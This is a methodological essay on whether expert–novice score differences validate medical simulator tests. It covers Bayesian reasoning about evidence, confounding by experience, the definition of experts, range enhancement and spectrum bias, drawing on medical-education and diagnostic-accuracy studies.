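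### How far a result should change an investigator's mind

Scientists can reasonably gain confidence in a hypothesis when its prediction is confirmed, although treating the confirmation as proof would be affirming the consequent, a mistake in deductive logic. How much confidence they should gain depends on how likely the same result would have been if the hypothesis were false. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from any study.

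Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that her test measures the intended skill and that it measures something else that grows with experience. If it measures the skill, the chance that her study finds a difference is 0.95. If it measures the other thing, the chance is 0.80. After she finds a difference, the probability that the test measures the skill is

(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.54

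She started at 0.50, so she has learned almost nothing. If she finds no difference, the probability is

(0.50 × 0.05) ÷ (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.025 ÷ 0.125 = 0.20

A likelihood ratio is the chance of a result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. A ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis. Here the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, for a difference and 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, for a missing difference.

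Repeating the study would add less evidence than independent studies would, because the same flaw could produce the same result each time. If the test really measures sterile technique, senior physicians will beat students on it in the second hospital for the same reason as in the first. Five independent studies that all found a difference would raise the probability that the test is valid to about 0.70, so five repeats would leave it lower than that.

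The missing difference was informative only because the study was very likely to detect a real one. Suppose a smaller study has a 0.60 chance of finding a difference if the test measures the skill and a 0.50 chance if it measures something else. A study with 16 people per group has roughly that 0.60 chance when the true *d* is 0.8. Finding no difference then lowers the probability that the test measures the skill only to 0.44.

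| Assumptions (all illustrative) | Chance of a difference if the test measures the skill | Chance of a difference if it does not | Probability after a difference | Probability after no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large study; the rival explanation is something else that grows with experience | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Small study; same rival | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Large study; the rival explanation is that scores are mostly luck | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

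Cook and Hatala call a failure to find the expected difference "powerful evidence of score invalidity". That is about right for a large study but too strong for a small one. An investigator with a dozen people in each group would miss a true difference of *d* = 0.8 slightly more often than not.

### Two studies that found no difference

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University studied how good doctors solve clinical problems, hoping to teach the method to students. They watched clinicians and students interview people trained to act as patients. According to Norman, the method was clear: the doctor thought of several possible diagnoses within a few minutes, then collected information to rule them in or out. This kind of reasoning looked like a skill that an examiner could score.

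Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem‐solving by medical students*, tested whether problem-solving skill grew with training. They randomly sampled students from three medical school classes, added a group of doctors for comparison, and also observed 22 students once a year from before their hospital placements until their first year after graduation. Each participant was filmed examining a simulated patient, then watched the recording and described what they had been thinking. The researchers coded these accounts into several measures of the reasoning process and four measures of the outcome, such as whether the diagnosis was right.

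Neufeld and colleagues found that most of the process measures were unrelated to level of education, although diagnostic and management outcomes improved with education. The only process measure related to both education and outcome scored the content of the person's hypotheses. They concluded that the reasoning process stays fairly constant from entry to medical school until practice.

A lack of significant differences is usually poor grounds for saying that something stays constant. This conclusion is stronger than most because the outcome measures, which came from the same people and the same encounters, did vary with education. The doctors evidently had something that the students lacked, the simulated patients allowed them to show it, and the study was large enough to detect it. The results cast doubt on the idea that doctors get better by acquiring a general method of reasoning. Related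 studies gave another reason to doubt it. Success on one case hardly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would be odd if a general skill were at work. Norman describes how researchers then stopped focusing on the reasoning process and turned to what experts know. He advises examiners to check whether a student gets the right answer on many short cases instead of scrutinizing how she reasons through one or two.

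The other well-known failure concerned checklists. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of timed stations, often with an actor playing a patient. An examiner may tick off the candidate's actions on a checklist or give an overall rating. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians at two 15-minute psychiatry stations. The overall ratings rose with experience, but the checklist scores did not. Low statistical power is a less likely explanation for the checklist result because the ratings differed between the same small groups.

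This is probably because many checklists reward thoroughness. A student who asks every question on the list earns every mark, while an experienced doctor who suspects the answer early may skip half of them. Norman notes that doctors gain little from gathering and remembering large amounts of information about a patient, so thoroughness is a poor sign of expertise. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) followed up by videotaping three groups of the same kind and size, again in two 15-minute interviews. They assumed that experts interview differently from novices and that the usual measures were not designed with this in mind.

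On this account the fault lies in the scoring, which can be fixed without replacing the stations. *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014) reports an attempt to do this. Faculty at four Chicago-area medical schools wrote six simulated cases with checklists of about 20 items, and four clinicians made shorter lists of the items that help to decide between competing diagnoses. When 155 final-year students took the cases, the actors filled in the short lists more accurately than the long ones. Their agreement with the correct record, measured by kappa (which allows for agreement by chance), was 0.84 for the short lists and 0.75 for the long ones. The study did not show whether experts would do better on the short lists.

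The 1999 result led to a general belief that ratings detect expertise and checklists do not. Wood and Pugh doubted that two psychiatry stations were enough to support this belief. They analysed 27 OSCE stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. This is good evidence against rejecting checklists in general. It does not quite contradict the earlier study, though, because the most senior participants in that study were practising physicians, and a fourth-year resident may not yet have started skipping questions.

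### What a missing difference condemns

When experts fail to outscore novices, the result alone does not show why. Besides the three explanations that Cronbach and Meehl give for a failed prediction, the simulator may prevent experts from using their skill, or the tasks may be so easy that everyone does well.

Norman's review describes a case in which researchers misjudged what the job requires. Chess masters who see a mid-game position for five seconds can typically put about 80 per cent of the pieces back in place, and this kind of recall is the best single measure of chess expertise. Investigators expected expert doctors to have the same advantage in recalling details of patients, but mostly failed to find it. Norman writes that, in hindsight, they had not understood the task, since a chess player must keep track of every piece while a doctor can ignore most of a patient's file. This result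 is a good reason to reject recall as a test of diagnostic skill, but it does not suggest that the doctors lacked expertise.

Whether experts outscore novices on a measure can depend on the cases. Experts recalled more than novices when investigators allowed less time or made the cases more complex. In some studies of kidney medicine, where doctors have to interpret complicated sets of laboratory results, expertise went with better memory for the numbers. In several studies experts used less basic science than relative novices to explain a case, but on very difficult kidney cases they used far more. An investigator who tested only one level of difficulty could therefore have found experts ahead of or behind novices on the same measure, depending on the level.

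The most useful safeguard is a second measure on which the groups ought to differ. Neufeld and colleagues had diagnostic outcomes as their second measure, and Hodges and colleagues had overall ratings. If the simulator itself is in doubt, the second measure has to come from outside it. Kaempf and colleagues, for example, graded helicopter instructors in the aircraft before the same instructors failed in the simulator. The British study of airline pilots had no such measure of flying skill, so the lack of a relation between ratings and flying hours is hard to interpret.

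Doubt about who counts as an expert especially weakens the evidence, as the large study in the earlier example can show. If there were a one-in-five chance that its supposed experts were no better at the skill than the novices, the chance of finding a difference with a test that measures the skill would drop from 0.95 to 0.77. This assumes that such a test would find a difference only 5 per cent of the time when the groups are equally skilled. If the test measures something else that grows with experience, such as familiarity with hospital equipment, the chance is still 0.80. Finding a difference would now lower the probability that the test measures the skill very slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, and finding none would raise it to 0.53. These numbers are as illustrative as the others, but in general a missing difference counts against a test only to the extent that the investigator is sure the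 experts are more skilled than the novices.

### The case for a cheap screen

Cook still sees a use for expert–novice comparisons, which are quick and inexpensive. He says they are most interesting when they find no difference between groups that should differ, or a difference between groups that should not. Professionalism, for instance, should not vary with level of training, so a professionalism score that rose steadily with seniority would be suspect. An investigator can therefore use the comparison as a screen, spending an afternoon checking a simulation-based test for obvious flaws before spending a year watching surgeons operate.

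The comparison catches some kinds of bad test better than others. With the figures in the last row of the table, 95 of 100 tests that measure the intended skill would pass, compared with only 5 of 100 tests whose scores are mostly luck. But if the bad tests measure something else that grows with experience, 80 of 100 would pass. The comparison is therefore most useful early in development, when sensors misread and scoring rules contain errors, so there is a serious possibility that scores are mostly luck. Once a maker has a working simulator and sensible-looking scores, that possibility is mostly ruled out and the comparison adds little.

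A confirmed difference between experts and novices is informative when the rival explanation predicts no difference or predicts that novices will do better. Suppose a critic says that a virtual-reality trainer mainly rewards experience with video games. If the students in the study have played more video games than the senior surgeons, the critic should expect the students to score higher, and a clear advantage for the surgeons would count against the criticism. Investigators can set up such a test by deciding which rival explanation worries them most, then recruiting groups for which it predicts a different result than surgical skill would.

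Radkowitsch, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, defend the comparison on other grounds. They built a computer simulation in which a medical student plays an internist, reads a patient's file and asks a simulated radiologist for a scan. The radiologist rejects requests not justified with the relevant information, and the share of requests accepted is used as a score for skill at sharing information. The researchers compared 45 students in the middle of medical school, 28 advanced students and 25 practising doctors on five cases.

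The advanced students and the doctors both outscored the less advanced students on diagnostic accuracy, efficiency (accuracy relative to time taken) and information sharing, but did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three. Some cases were too easy, with up to 94 per cent of participants diagnosing them correctly, and the researchers later made them harder. They also cite earlier findings that experts differ from intermediates more in speed than in accuracy. That could be right, but the doctors' advantage in efficiency was not significant in their data. With groups of this size, the study could easily have missed any difference with a *d* below about 0.8.

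Radkowitsch and colleagues reply to the grey-hair objection that they use the comparison to show that the simulation can detect differences in competence between groups, not to prove what it measures. They want to run experiments that compare the average gains of students who learn under different conditions, and they have no plans to judge individual students.

This is a fair reply to part of the objection. Cook's examples concern tests for judging individuals, and a score too crude for that can still pick up a difference between two group averages. A teaching experiment needs a measure on which people can improve, and the comparison gives some reason to think that theirs is one. Random assignment also deals with grey hair and everything else students bring with them, since on average these will be the same in each condition.

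But the reply is still about differences in competence, and the comparison shows only differences in scores. The information-sharing score might depend largely on knowing what radiologists expect to see on a request form. Advanced students and doctors would then do better because they have filled in more forms. A lesson on filling in forms would also raise scores, and random assignment would correctly show that the lesson caused the rise, but not that the students had become better at deciding what a colleague needs to know. The score also calls for caution because its Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability based on how consistently people score across cases, was only .33. Radkowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that this measure needs improvement.

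## Other ways in which experts differ from novices

Doctors who have filled in many radiology request forms have usually also seen many patients, so a score that depends on familiarity with the forms will rise with clinical skill. Confounding in expert–novice comparisons usually takes this form, with several possible causes for a group difference and no way to separate them within the study.

### A causal diagram

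In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. A diagram for a surgical simulator would start with experience and end with the simulator score. The simulator's maker is interested in the path from experience to the intended skill, and from that skill to the score. Other arrows lead from experience to age, technical vocabulary, familiarity with instruments, knowledge of what graders reward, and confidence, and each of these has its own arrow to the score.

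Experts are also a selected group. A trainee with steady hands is more likely to finish training and stay in the job, so aptitude affects who becomes experienced and also directly affects the test score.

| What comes with experience | Likely effect on experts' scores | How a study could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Lowers them on timed tasks | Compare older and younger people with the same experience, such as late entrants to the profession |
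| Technical vocabulary | Raises them if novices don't understand the instructions | Give half the novices, chosen at random, instructions in plain language |
| Familiarity with instruments | Raises them if the simulator's handles work like real ones, lowers them if they work differently | Add a non-surgical exercise that uses the same handles |
| Knowledge of what graders reward | Raises them, unless the scoring rules penalize the way experts work | Explain the scoring rules to half of each group |
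| Confidence | Raises them when a person does the grading | Have other graders score silent recordings that show only the hands |
| Survival through selection | Raises them, because weaker trainees have left | Test everyone at entry and see whether those who later leave had scored lower |

Since some of these effects count against experts, confounding can hide real skill as well as imitate it.

Age is the hardest difference to isolate. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, review evidence that the speed of even simple mental operations declines steadily from early adulthood, while established knowledge holds up until about 80. Age should therefore lower a surgeon's score more on a timed exercise than on a knowledge quiz. But older doctors also trained longer ago, learned standards that may have changed since, have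 seen more patients, and have often narrowed their practice to a specialty. Caddick and colleagues consider these factors so closely correlated that they usually can't be distinguished.

Selection is easier to study if investigators start early enough. In *Pilot Selection Methods*, Carretta and Ree (2000) describe a wartime experiment in which the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on five aptitude tests. A composite of the tests correlated .64 with the outcome of training, and a test of physical coordination correlated .40. The people who did well in training therefore tended to have better coordination before they started. Experienced pilots would probably beat new applicants on a coordination task even if flying had not improved their coordination.

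An investigator who studied only the applicants who met the usual selection standards would have missed this. Among those 136 applicants, the correlation was only .18 for the composite and −.03 for the coordination test. Coordination seemed not to matter because the standards had excluded people with poor coordination.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers usually define experts by something easy to look up. The Canadian flight study used instructor pilots with at least 100 hours in the aircraft, and De Witte and colleagues used surgeons who had done more than 100 operations. McAbee (2018), in *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for Research on Expertise*, calls the designation of experts "often arbitrary and ad hoc". Few fields have an accepted standard of performance like chess ratings, which players earn by winning games.

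A job title shows that an employer or professional body once judged someone good enough, and years in practice show how long that person has had to learn. Case counts are more closely related to skill, because surgeons learn an operation by doing it, but they don't show how well the operations went, and they may cover different operations from the ones the test simulates.

Surgeons can be experienced in an operation but close to novices at some of the procedures being tested. *Simulation of advanced cataract surgery* (Jacobsen, Konge and colleagues, 2020) tested exercises for experienced eye surgeons on the Eyesi, a virtual-reality simulator, and grouped the surgeons by how many cataracts they had removed. The five surgeons in the middle group had removed a median of 1,000. But two of the four exercises involved a Malyugin ring, a device that holds the pupil open, and these surgeons had inserted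 a median of only 15. At least one had never inserted any. A third exercise was capsulorhexis, making a round opening in the capsule around the lens, in an eye with a white cataract. The middle group had done this a median of two times.

In 1991, the psychologists Ericsson and Smith argued for a stricter definition of expertise, proposing that researchers study reproducibly superior performance instead of people whom others recognize as experts. As Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) describe this approach, researchers give people standardized tasks that represent the work and measure the results objectively, rather than relying on credentials, education or raters' estimates.

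Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, writes that people whom their peers regard as experts are sometimes no better than novices, even at tasks central to their work, such as picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. In one study, expert auditors disagreed with each other more than auditors with less experience did. *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* likewise reports that psychotherapists' training and years of experience were unrelated to how well their patients did.

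Ericsson adds that years of routine work change people in ways unrelated to how well they perform. Doctors' handwriting, for example, is less legible than that of other health professionals, so a test of bad handwriting might separate doctors from nurses about as well as the grey hair index separates seniors from juniors. He also cites the suggestion that some experts keep their clients by projecting extreme self-confidence. An examiner who grades by general impression could reward that confidence too.

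Other recognized experts do perform better than novices when researchers test them. In *Truth and Transparency in Expertise Research*, Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019) summarize their experiments with qualified fingerprint examiners, who judged whether two prints came from the same finger. The examiners were consistently more accurate than novices, but they made mistakes, contrary to a longstanding belief that they were infallible. The job title therefore identified the more accurate group, but was a poor guide to how accurate that group was.

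Ericsson and Smith's definition is hard to apply to a new simulator because an investigator who picks experts by measured performance already needs a trustworthy measure of the skill. If she uses scores from another simulator, she has to ask how that one was validated. If she uses results from real operations, she already has a criterion, and sorting surgeons into two groups discards most of the information in it. She would learn more by correlating those results directly with the simulator scores, so the stricter definition helps mainly by replacing the expert–novice comparison with a correlational study.

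### Years in practice and quality of care

The best-known evidence against using years as a measure of expertise is *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005), which covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of these (52 per cent), performance fell with experience on every outcome measured. In 13, it fell on some outcomes and was unrelated to experience on the rest, and another 13 found no association on any outcome. Performance rose on at least one outcome and fell on none in only two evaluations, and in the remaining two it rose and then fell.

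Of the 62 evaluations, 55 measured what doctors knew or whether they followed recommended standards of care, and only seven measured what happened to patients. Choudhry and colleagues considered the strongest of the seven to be a study of 39,007 people in hospital with heart attacks, in which mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for every year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27, so the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

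Caddick and colleagues suggest that knowledge may have fallen so consistently because the review covered the period in which medicine was adopting evidence-based practice. The older doctors had trained before the change and the younger ones during or after it, so the decline could be specific to one generation of doctors rather than an effect of ageing or experience in general.

Later findings are less negative. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers 63 evaluations published between June 2004 and November 2020. Quality was at least partly better with more experience in 27 (43 per cent), showed no association with experience in 22 (35 per cent), and was at least partly worse with more experience in 14 (22 per cent). The benefit of experience was clearest for safety, particularly in surgery.

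*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 17 observational studies, also found that the pattern depends on the field. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, although the results for deaths linked to the operation itself were inconsistent. In the three studies of non-surgical care, patients of younger doctors did better. Heybati and colleagues rated seven of the 17 studies as having a severe or critical risk of bias, and the cutoff for an "older" surgeon ranged from 45 to 65.

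These reviews mostly compare qualified doctors with each other, so they give little reason to doubt that a senior surgeon operates better than a medical student. Ericsson himself lists medical specialists, who diagnose far more accurately than advanced students, among his examples of real expert performance. The reviews cast more doubt on comparisons between junior and senior doctors. In one study of 454 physicians that Choudhry and colleagues reviewed, those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care, so an investigator who used the longest-serving doctors as experts would have excluded the best-performing group.

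### What mislabelled experts do to the gap

Suppose that real experts outscore novices by one standard deviation on a test that measures the intended skill, so *d* is 1. If 30 per cent of the people whom an investigator calls experts are no better than the novices, the difference between the group averages drops to 0.7. The supposed experts' scores also become more spread out, which brings *d* down to about 0.67. By the earlier formula, the investigator would then need about 36 people per group, instead of 16, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

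Mislabelling weakens some tests more than others. Suppose a second test measures only technical vocabulary, which everyone with the job title knows, whether or not they are good at the job. If *d* on this test is 1 for the real experts, it is also 1 for the mislabelled ones, so the observed gap stays at 1.

| Test (illustrative) | *d* if all the experts are real | *d* if 30 per cent are no better than novices at the skill |
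|---|---|---|
| Measures the intended skill | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Measures vocabulary that comes with the job | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A test developer who built both tests and kept the one with the larger gap between experts and novices would keep the wrong one. The more loosely investigators define experts, the more the comparison favours tests that measure what everyone in the job has in common.

### Familiarity with the simulator

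People also get better at using a particular simulator, sometimes within minutes. Jacobsen and colleagues tried to limit this effect in the cataract study by excluding anyone who had trained on the Eyesi for more than two hours in the previous six months. They gave the remaining 20 people a ten-minute introduction and one warm-up run through all four exercises, followed by two runs that counted. Each exercise was worth up to 100 points. Ten participants were residents who had never performed cataract surgery, and five were experts who had each removed more than 2,000 cataracts.

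| Mean score, first run → second run | 10 novices | 5 experienced surgeons | 5 experts | *p*, first → second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting the ring | 19 → 21 | 7 → 55 | 57 → 37 | .021 → .227 |
| Removing the ring | 9 → 15 | 77 → 65 | 51 → 45 | <.001 → .041 |
| Capsulorhexis | 24 → 41 | 72 → 65 | 56 → 75 | .019 → .132 |
| Vitrectomy after a torn capsule | 37 → 64 | 75 → 55 | 39 → 67 | .120 → .903 |

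On capsulorhexis, the novices' average almost doubled from the first run to the second, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. With only the first run, this exercise would have counted as one that separates novices from surgeons.

The result is easy to overstate. The two groups of surgeons combined led the novices by 40 points on the first run and by 29 on the second. A 29-point lead is large, and it fell short of statistical significance because there were only 20 people and their scores varied widely. Chance could also easily account for the 11-point drop in the lead. The study does show that whether a test is found to separate the groups can depend on which attempt the investigator counts.

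The scores for inserting the ring give more reason for caution. On the first run, the groups differed significantly, but the experienced surgeons averaged 7 points, fewer than the novices. The statistical test compared all three groups at once, so it could detect a difference even if the groups were in the wrong order. On the second run, the experienced surgeons overtook the experts.

Jacobsen and colleagues suspect that their warm-up was too short and that people were still getting used to the equipment. But they also warn that too long a warm-up would significantly reduce the difference between novices and surgeons. If half an hour's practice can remove the difference, either the simulator teaches the surgical skill remarkably fast or much of the original difference was in handling the simulator, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

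Familiarity with real surgery can also be a handicap on a simulator. The vitrectomy exercise, in which the user removes gel that has come forward through a torn lens capsule, did not separate the groups on either run. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that surgeons can approach this problem in several ways, but the simulator rewards only one and penalizes the others. Habit might therefore have hindered the surgeons but not the novices. An investigator could check this plausible explanation by asking surgeons beforehand which approach they use and comparing those who use the rewarded one with the rest.

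Experience with video games could be another advantage for novices, who tend to be younger. The cataract residents had a median age of 32, and both groups of surgeons had a median age of 43. If gaming helps people control instruments while watching a screen, the comparison understates how much better the surgeons are at surgery. Investigators can check whether novices who play more games score higher, since none of the novices has surgical experience that could affect the result. The cataract questionnaire asked about age, dexterity, depth perception and surgical experience, but not about video games. Even a clear correlation would not show whether games improve coordination or people with good coordination enjoy games. To find out, investigators would have to randomly assign some novices to play games for a few weeks before the test.

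### Designs that separate the causes

Investigators can add a group that has the suspected by-product but not the intended skill. If the worry is that a suturing test measures only sterile technique, they could recruit theatre nurses who scrub every day but don't suture. If the nurses score like surgeons, the worry is justified. If they score like students, sterile technique probably doesn't explain the surgeons' higher scores, although surgeons and nurses also differ in how they were selected and trained.

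The cataract study happened to come close to this design. The residents had given a median of 400 injections into the eye, compared with 500 for the experienced surgeons and 100 for the experts. Jacobsen and colleagues list such experience as a limitation because it may have narrowed the gap between the groups. But it also makes the remaining gap more informative, because the surgeons' lead in removing the ring is unlikely to come merely from being used to putting a needle into an eye.

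Matching the groups on hours of simulator practice reduces differences in familiarity but may not remove them, since people learn at different rates. A better approach is to let everyone practise until their scores stop improving and then compare the groups. Any remaining gap must come from something that simulator practice doesn't provide. This could be surgical skill, but it could also be aptitude, because the surgeons have been through a selection process. If the gap closes, the investigator still has to find out whether the novices have learned surgical skills or only how to use the simulator. Recruiting surgeons who already have many simulator hours is quicker, but they may not be typical surgeons. For example, they may teach on the simulator.

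A third possibility is to add a task on which experts should have no advantage. Researchers studying chess recall also tested players on boards with randomly placed pieces. Masters lost most of their advantage, so better general memory could not explain their recall of positions from real games. A simulator maker could add a similar exercise that uses the same handles and screen but involves no surgery, such as moving coloured blocks. If surgeons outperform novices by as much on the blocks as on the simulated operation, the operation score probably reflects familiarity with the equipment or general coordination.

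The investigator should compare the size of the expert–novice gap on the operation with the size of the gap on the block exercise. Finding a significant difference only on the operation is not enough, because the block exercise might be so easy that everyone does well, or too unreliable to detect a difference. It is also hard to be sure that a control task needs none of the skill being tested, since moving blocks with long instruments may itself be part of surgical skill.

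Caddick and colleagues describe a 1988 study that applied this idea to American internists taking a certification exam. Some questions were about standards of care that had changed over the previous 30 years, and others were about standards that had not. Older doctors did worse only on the first kind. A general decline in memory or reasoning should have lowered their scores on both, so it is more likely that they had not kept up with the changes. Caddick and colleagues caution that continuing education has changed a great deal since then, and that doctors may keep up selectively with what matters in their own practice.

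Unlike these methods, statistical control needs no extra participants or tasks. Carretta and Ree recommend it for studies of pilot aptitude. Among 171 F-15 pilots, an ability test correlated only .10 with ratings of situational awareness, which is a pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft. When the researchers held F-15 flying experience constant, the correlation rose to .17. This was the right adjustment for their question because they wanted to know what ability contributes apart from experience.

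In an expert–novice comparison, the same adjustment would remove the difference in skill. Surgeons acquire skill through experience, and experience also defines the groups, so holding it constant leaves no group difference to explain. Investigators can instead adjust for a by-product of experience, such as age, but only if the groups overlap on it. In the cataract study, the novices were aged 30 to 38 and the surgeons 38 to 54, so any estimate of how a 50-year-old novice would have scored would be a guess.

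The problem remains when the investigator has ratings of real operations as well as simulator scores. With *r* for a correlation, the correlation between scores and ratings with experience held constant is

(*r* of scores and ratings − *r* of scores and experience × *r* of ratings and experience) ÷ √[(1 − *r*² of scores and experience) × (1 − *r*² of ratings and experience)]

Suppose that scores and ratings each correlate .80 with experience and .64 with each other. The numerator of the adjusted correlation is then .64 − .80 × .80, which is zero. A count of grey hairs could produce these figures, and so could a simulator that measures what surgeons learn from experience but misses the differences between equally experienced surgeons. If scores and ratings instead correlated .75, the adjusted correlation would be about .31, which would be good evidence that the simulator measures something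 about surgical performance that experience alone does not capture. When the adjusted correlation is zero, the score adds nothing to experience as a guide to how well someone operates, though the simulator may still measure skill.

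## Why a gap between groups says little about individual scores

Residents who take a simulator test at the end of a course have all had much the same training, and their supervisor already knows how experienced they are. She wants to know which of them do the procedure better than the others, or well enough to try it on a patient. An expert–novice comparison checks only whether scores differ between people at opposite ends of a career, which is an easier distinction to make. A test can make that distinction and still be of little use to the supervisor, even if experience brings no confounding advantages and the score reflects only the intended skill and measurement error.

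### What pooling two groups does to the statistics

Suppose that each person's score is the sum of a true score, meaning their lasting level of skill, and an error that varies from one attempt to the next. Among novices, true scores have a variance of 1 and so do errors, and the same is true among experts. Reliability within either group, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences, is

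1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50

Now suppose that experts average 4 points more than novices, and an investigator analyses equal numbers of both together. Each group's mean is 2 points from the overall mean, which adds 2², or 4, to the variance of true scores and nothing to the variance of errors. Reliability becomes

(1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 4 + 1) = 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83

The test is the same, and each person's score is as uncertain as before. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen expert will outscore a randomly chosen novice about 98 per cent of the time. But of two randomly chosen novices, the more skilled will get the higher score only 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

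McAbee calls the underlying problem range enhancement. Recruiting from the extremes is an efficient way to find out whether an effect exists and in which direction. But it exaggerates the size of the effect, because performance varies more in the sample than in the population of interest.

Pooling can also produce a correlation between two measures that are unrelated in either group. Take suturing skill and knowledge of the hospital's paperwork, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Knowing how well a novice sutures tells you nothing about her paperwork, and the same goes for experts. If experts average 2 standard deviations higher on both, pooling equal groups adds 1 to the variance of each measure (half the gap, squared) and 1 to their covariance, which is the extent to which they vary together. The correlation is then

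1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.50

For equal groups that differ by *d* on both measures, the gap alone produces a correlation of *d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4). With the *d* of 4.2 from the wrist-fracture study, the correlation would be about .82. A high correlation in a mixed sample of students and senior surgeons may therefore do little more than restate the gap between them.

### Spectrum bias in diagnostic tests

Studies of diagnostic tests can have a similar problem, called spectrum bias. Investigators often evaluate a new test in a case-control study, recruiting people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, write that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls "the healthiest of the healthy". The test then looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where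 many people have mild disease or something that resembles it.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein. The paper explains that many diseases range continuously from clearly absent to clearly present, and every test has some error, so mistakes are concentrated among people near the cut-off. A pregnancy test, for instance, would seem to work better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because most women at the clinic are either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is, while the community includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

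Usher-Smith and colleagues show what this could mean for a family doctor, using a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In a case-control study with 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, both are 97 per cent. In the general population, sensitivity is 72 per cent and specificity 92 per cent. If a tenth of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78 per cent chance of being infected according to the first pair of figures, but a 50 per cent chance according to the second.

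Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, note that only a few projects have tried to measure how much flaws in study design distort estimates of accuracy. The best-known is by Lijmer and colleagues (1999), who compared studies with and without particular design features. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

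[sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

According to Pavlou and colleagues, Lijmer's team reviewed 184 studies and found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in case-control studies as in studies that recruited people with and without the disease together.

A threefold increase in the diagnostic odds ratio can mean only a modest rise in sensitivity and specificity. If both are 80 per cent, the ratio is 16 (4 × 4). Tripling it to 48 corresponds to raising both to about 87 per cent. That is still enough to change a decision about which test to buy. However, the drop in Usher-Smith's hypothetical test is much bigger than we would expect from Lijmer's average.

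Later estimates mostly point the same way but are less precise. Pavlou and colleagues also report that Rutjes and colleagues (2006) put the ratio at 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but the interval of 0.6 to 37.3 was compatible with no inflation. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect estimates of accuracy. Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses*, examined 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies. The odds of reporting good accuracy were 3.07 times as high for meta-analyses that mixed study designs as for those restricted to clinically relevant patients (interval 1.16 to 8.11).

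The size of the effect varies from one test to another. In *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, tests for IgM, an early antibody, had a sensitivity of 93.1 per cent in the ten case-control evaluations and 83.2 per cent in the 38 others. For tests for the later antibody, IgG, sensitivity was nearly the same in both groups of evaluations. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* and *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found similar accuracy with and without the case-control studies. These two checks are less likely to reveal a difference than a direct comparison of designs, because both estimates include the studies of other designs. In the tuberculosis review, only five studies remained after the exclusions, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59 to 92 per cent.

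Lijmer's figure is for medical tests, so the inflation in simulator studies need not be the same. The contrast between groups may well be more extreme there. The wrist-fracture study, for instance, included nobody between first-year residents and highly experienced surgeons.

QUADAS-3, an appraisal tool published in February 2026, gives reviewers of diagnostic studies a way to catch this kind of mismatch. They first define the ideal accuracy trial for their question. According to the University of Bristol, they then judge the participants in each study for risk of bias and for how well they fit the question. If the question is whether a simulator can certify residents at the end of a course, the ideal trial would test every resident who finishes the course over some period. A sample of medical students and consultants would include none of the residents the examiners have to decide about.

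### A test that separated the groups perfectly

Teslak, Post and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based assessment of upper abdominal ultrasound skills*, tested 25 third-year medical students who had never scanned a patient and five radiologists with a median of ten years' experience. The simulator has a robotic arm in place of the ultrasound probe and marks each of 60 measures as pass or fail, such as whether the user correctly labelled the gallbladder. Teslak and colleagues built the final test from the 37 measures on which the radiologists did significantly better. The students scored between 8 and 41 per cent on it, and the radiologists between 57 and 92 per cent.

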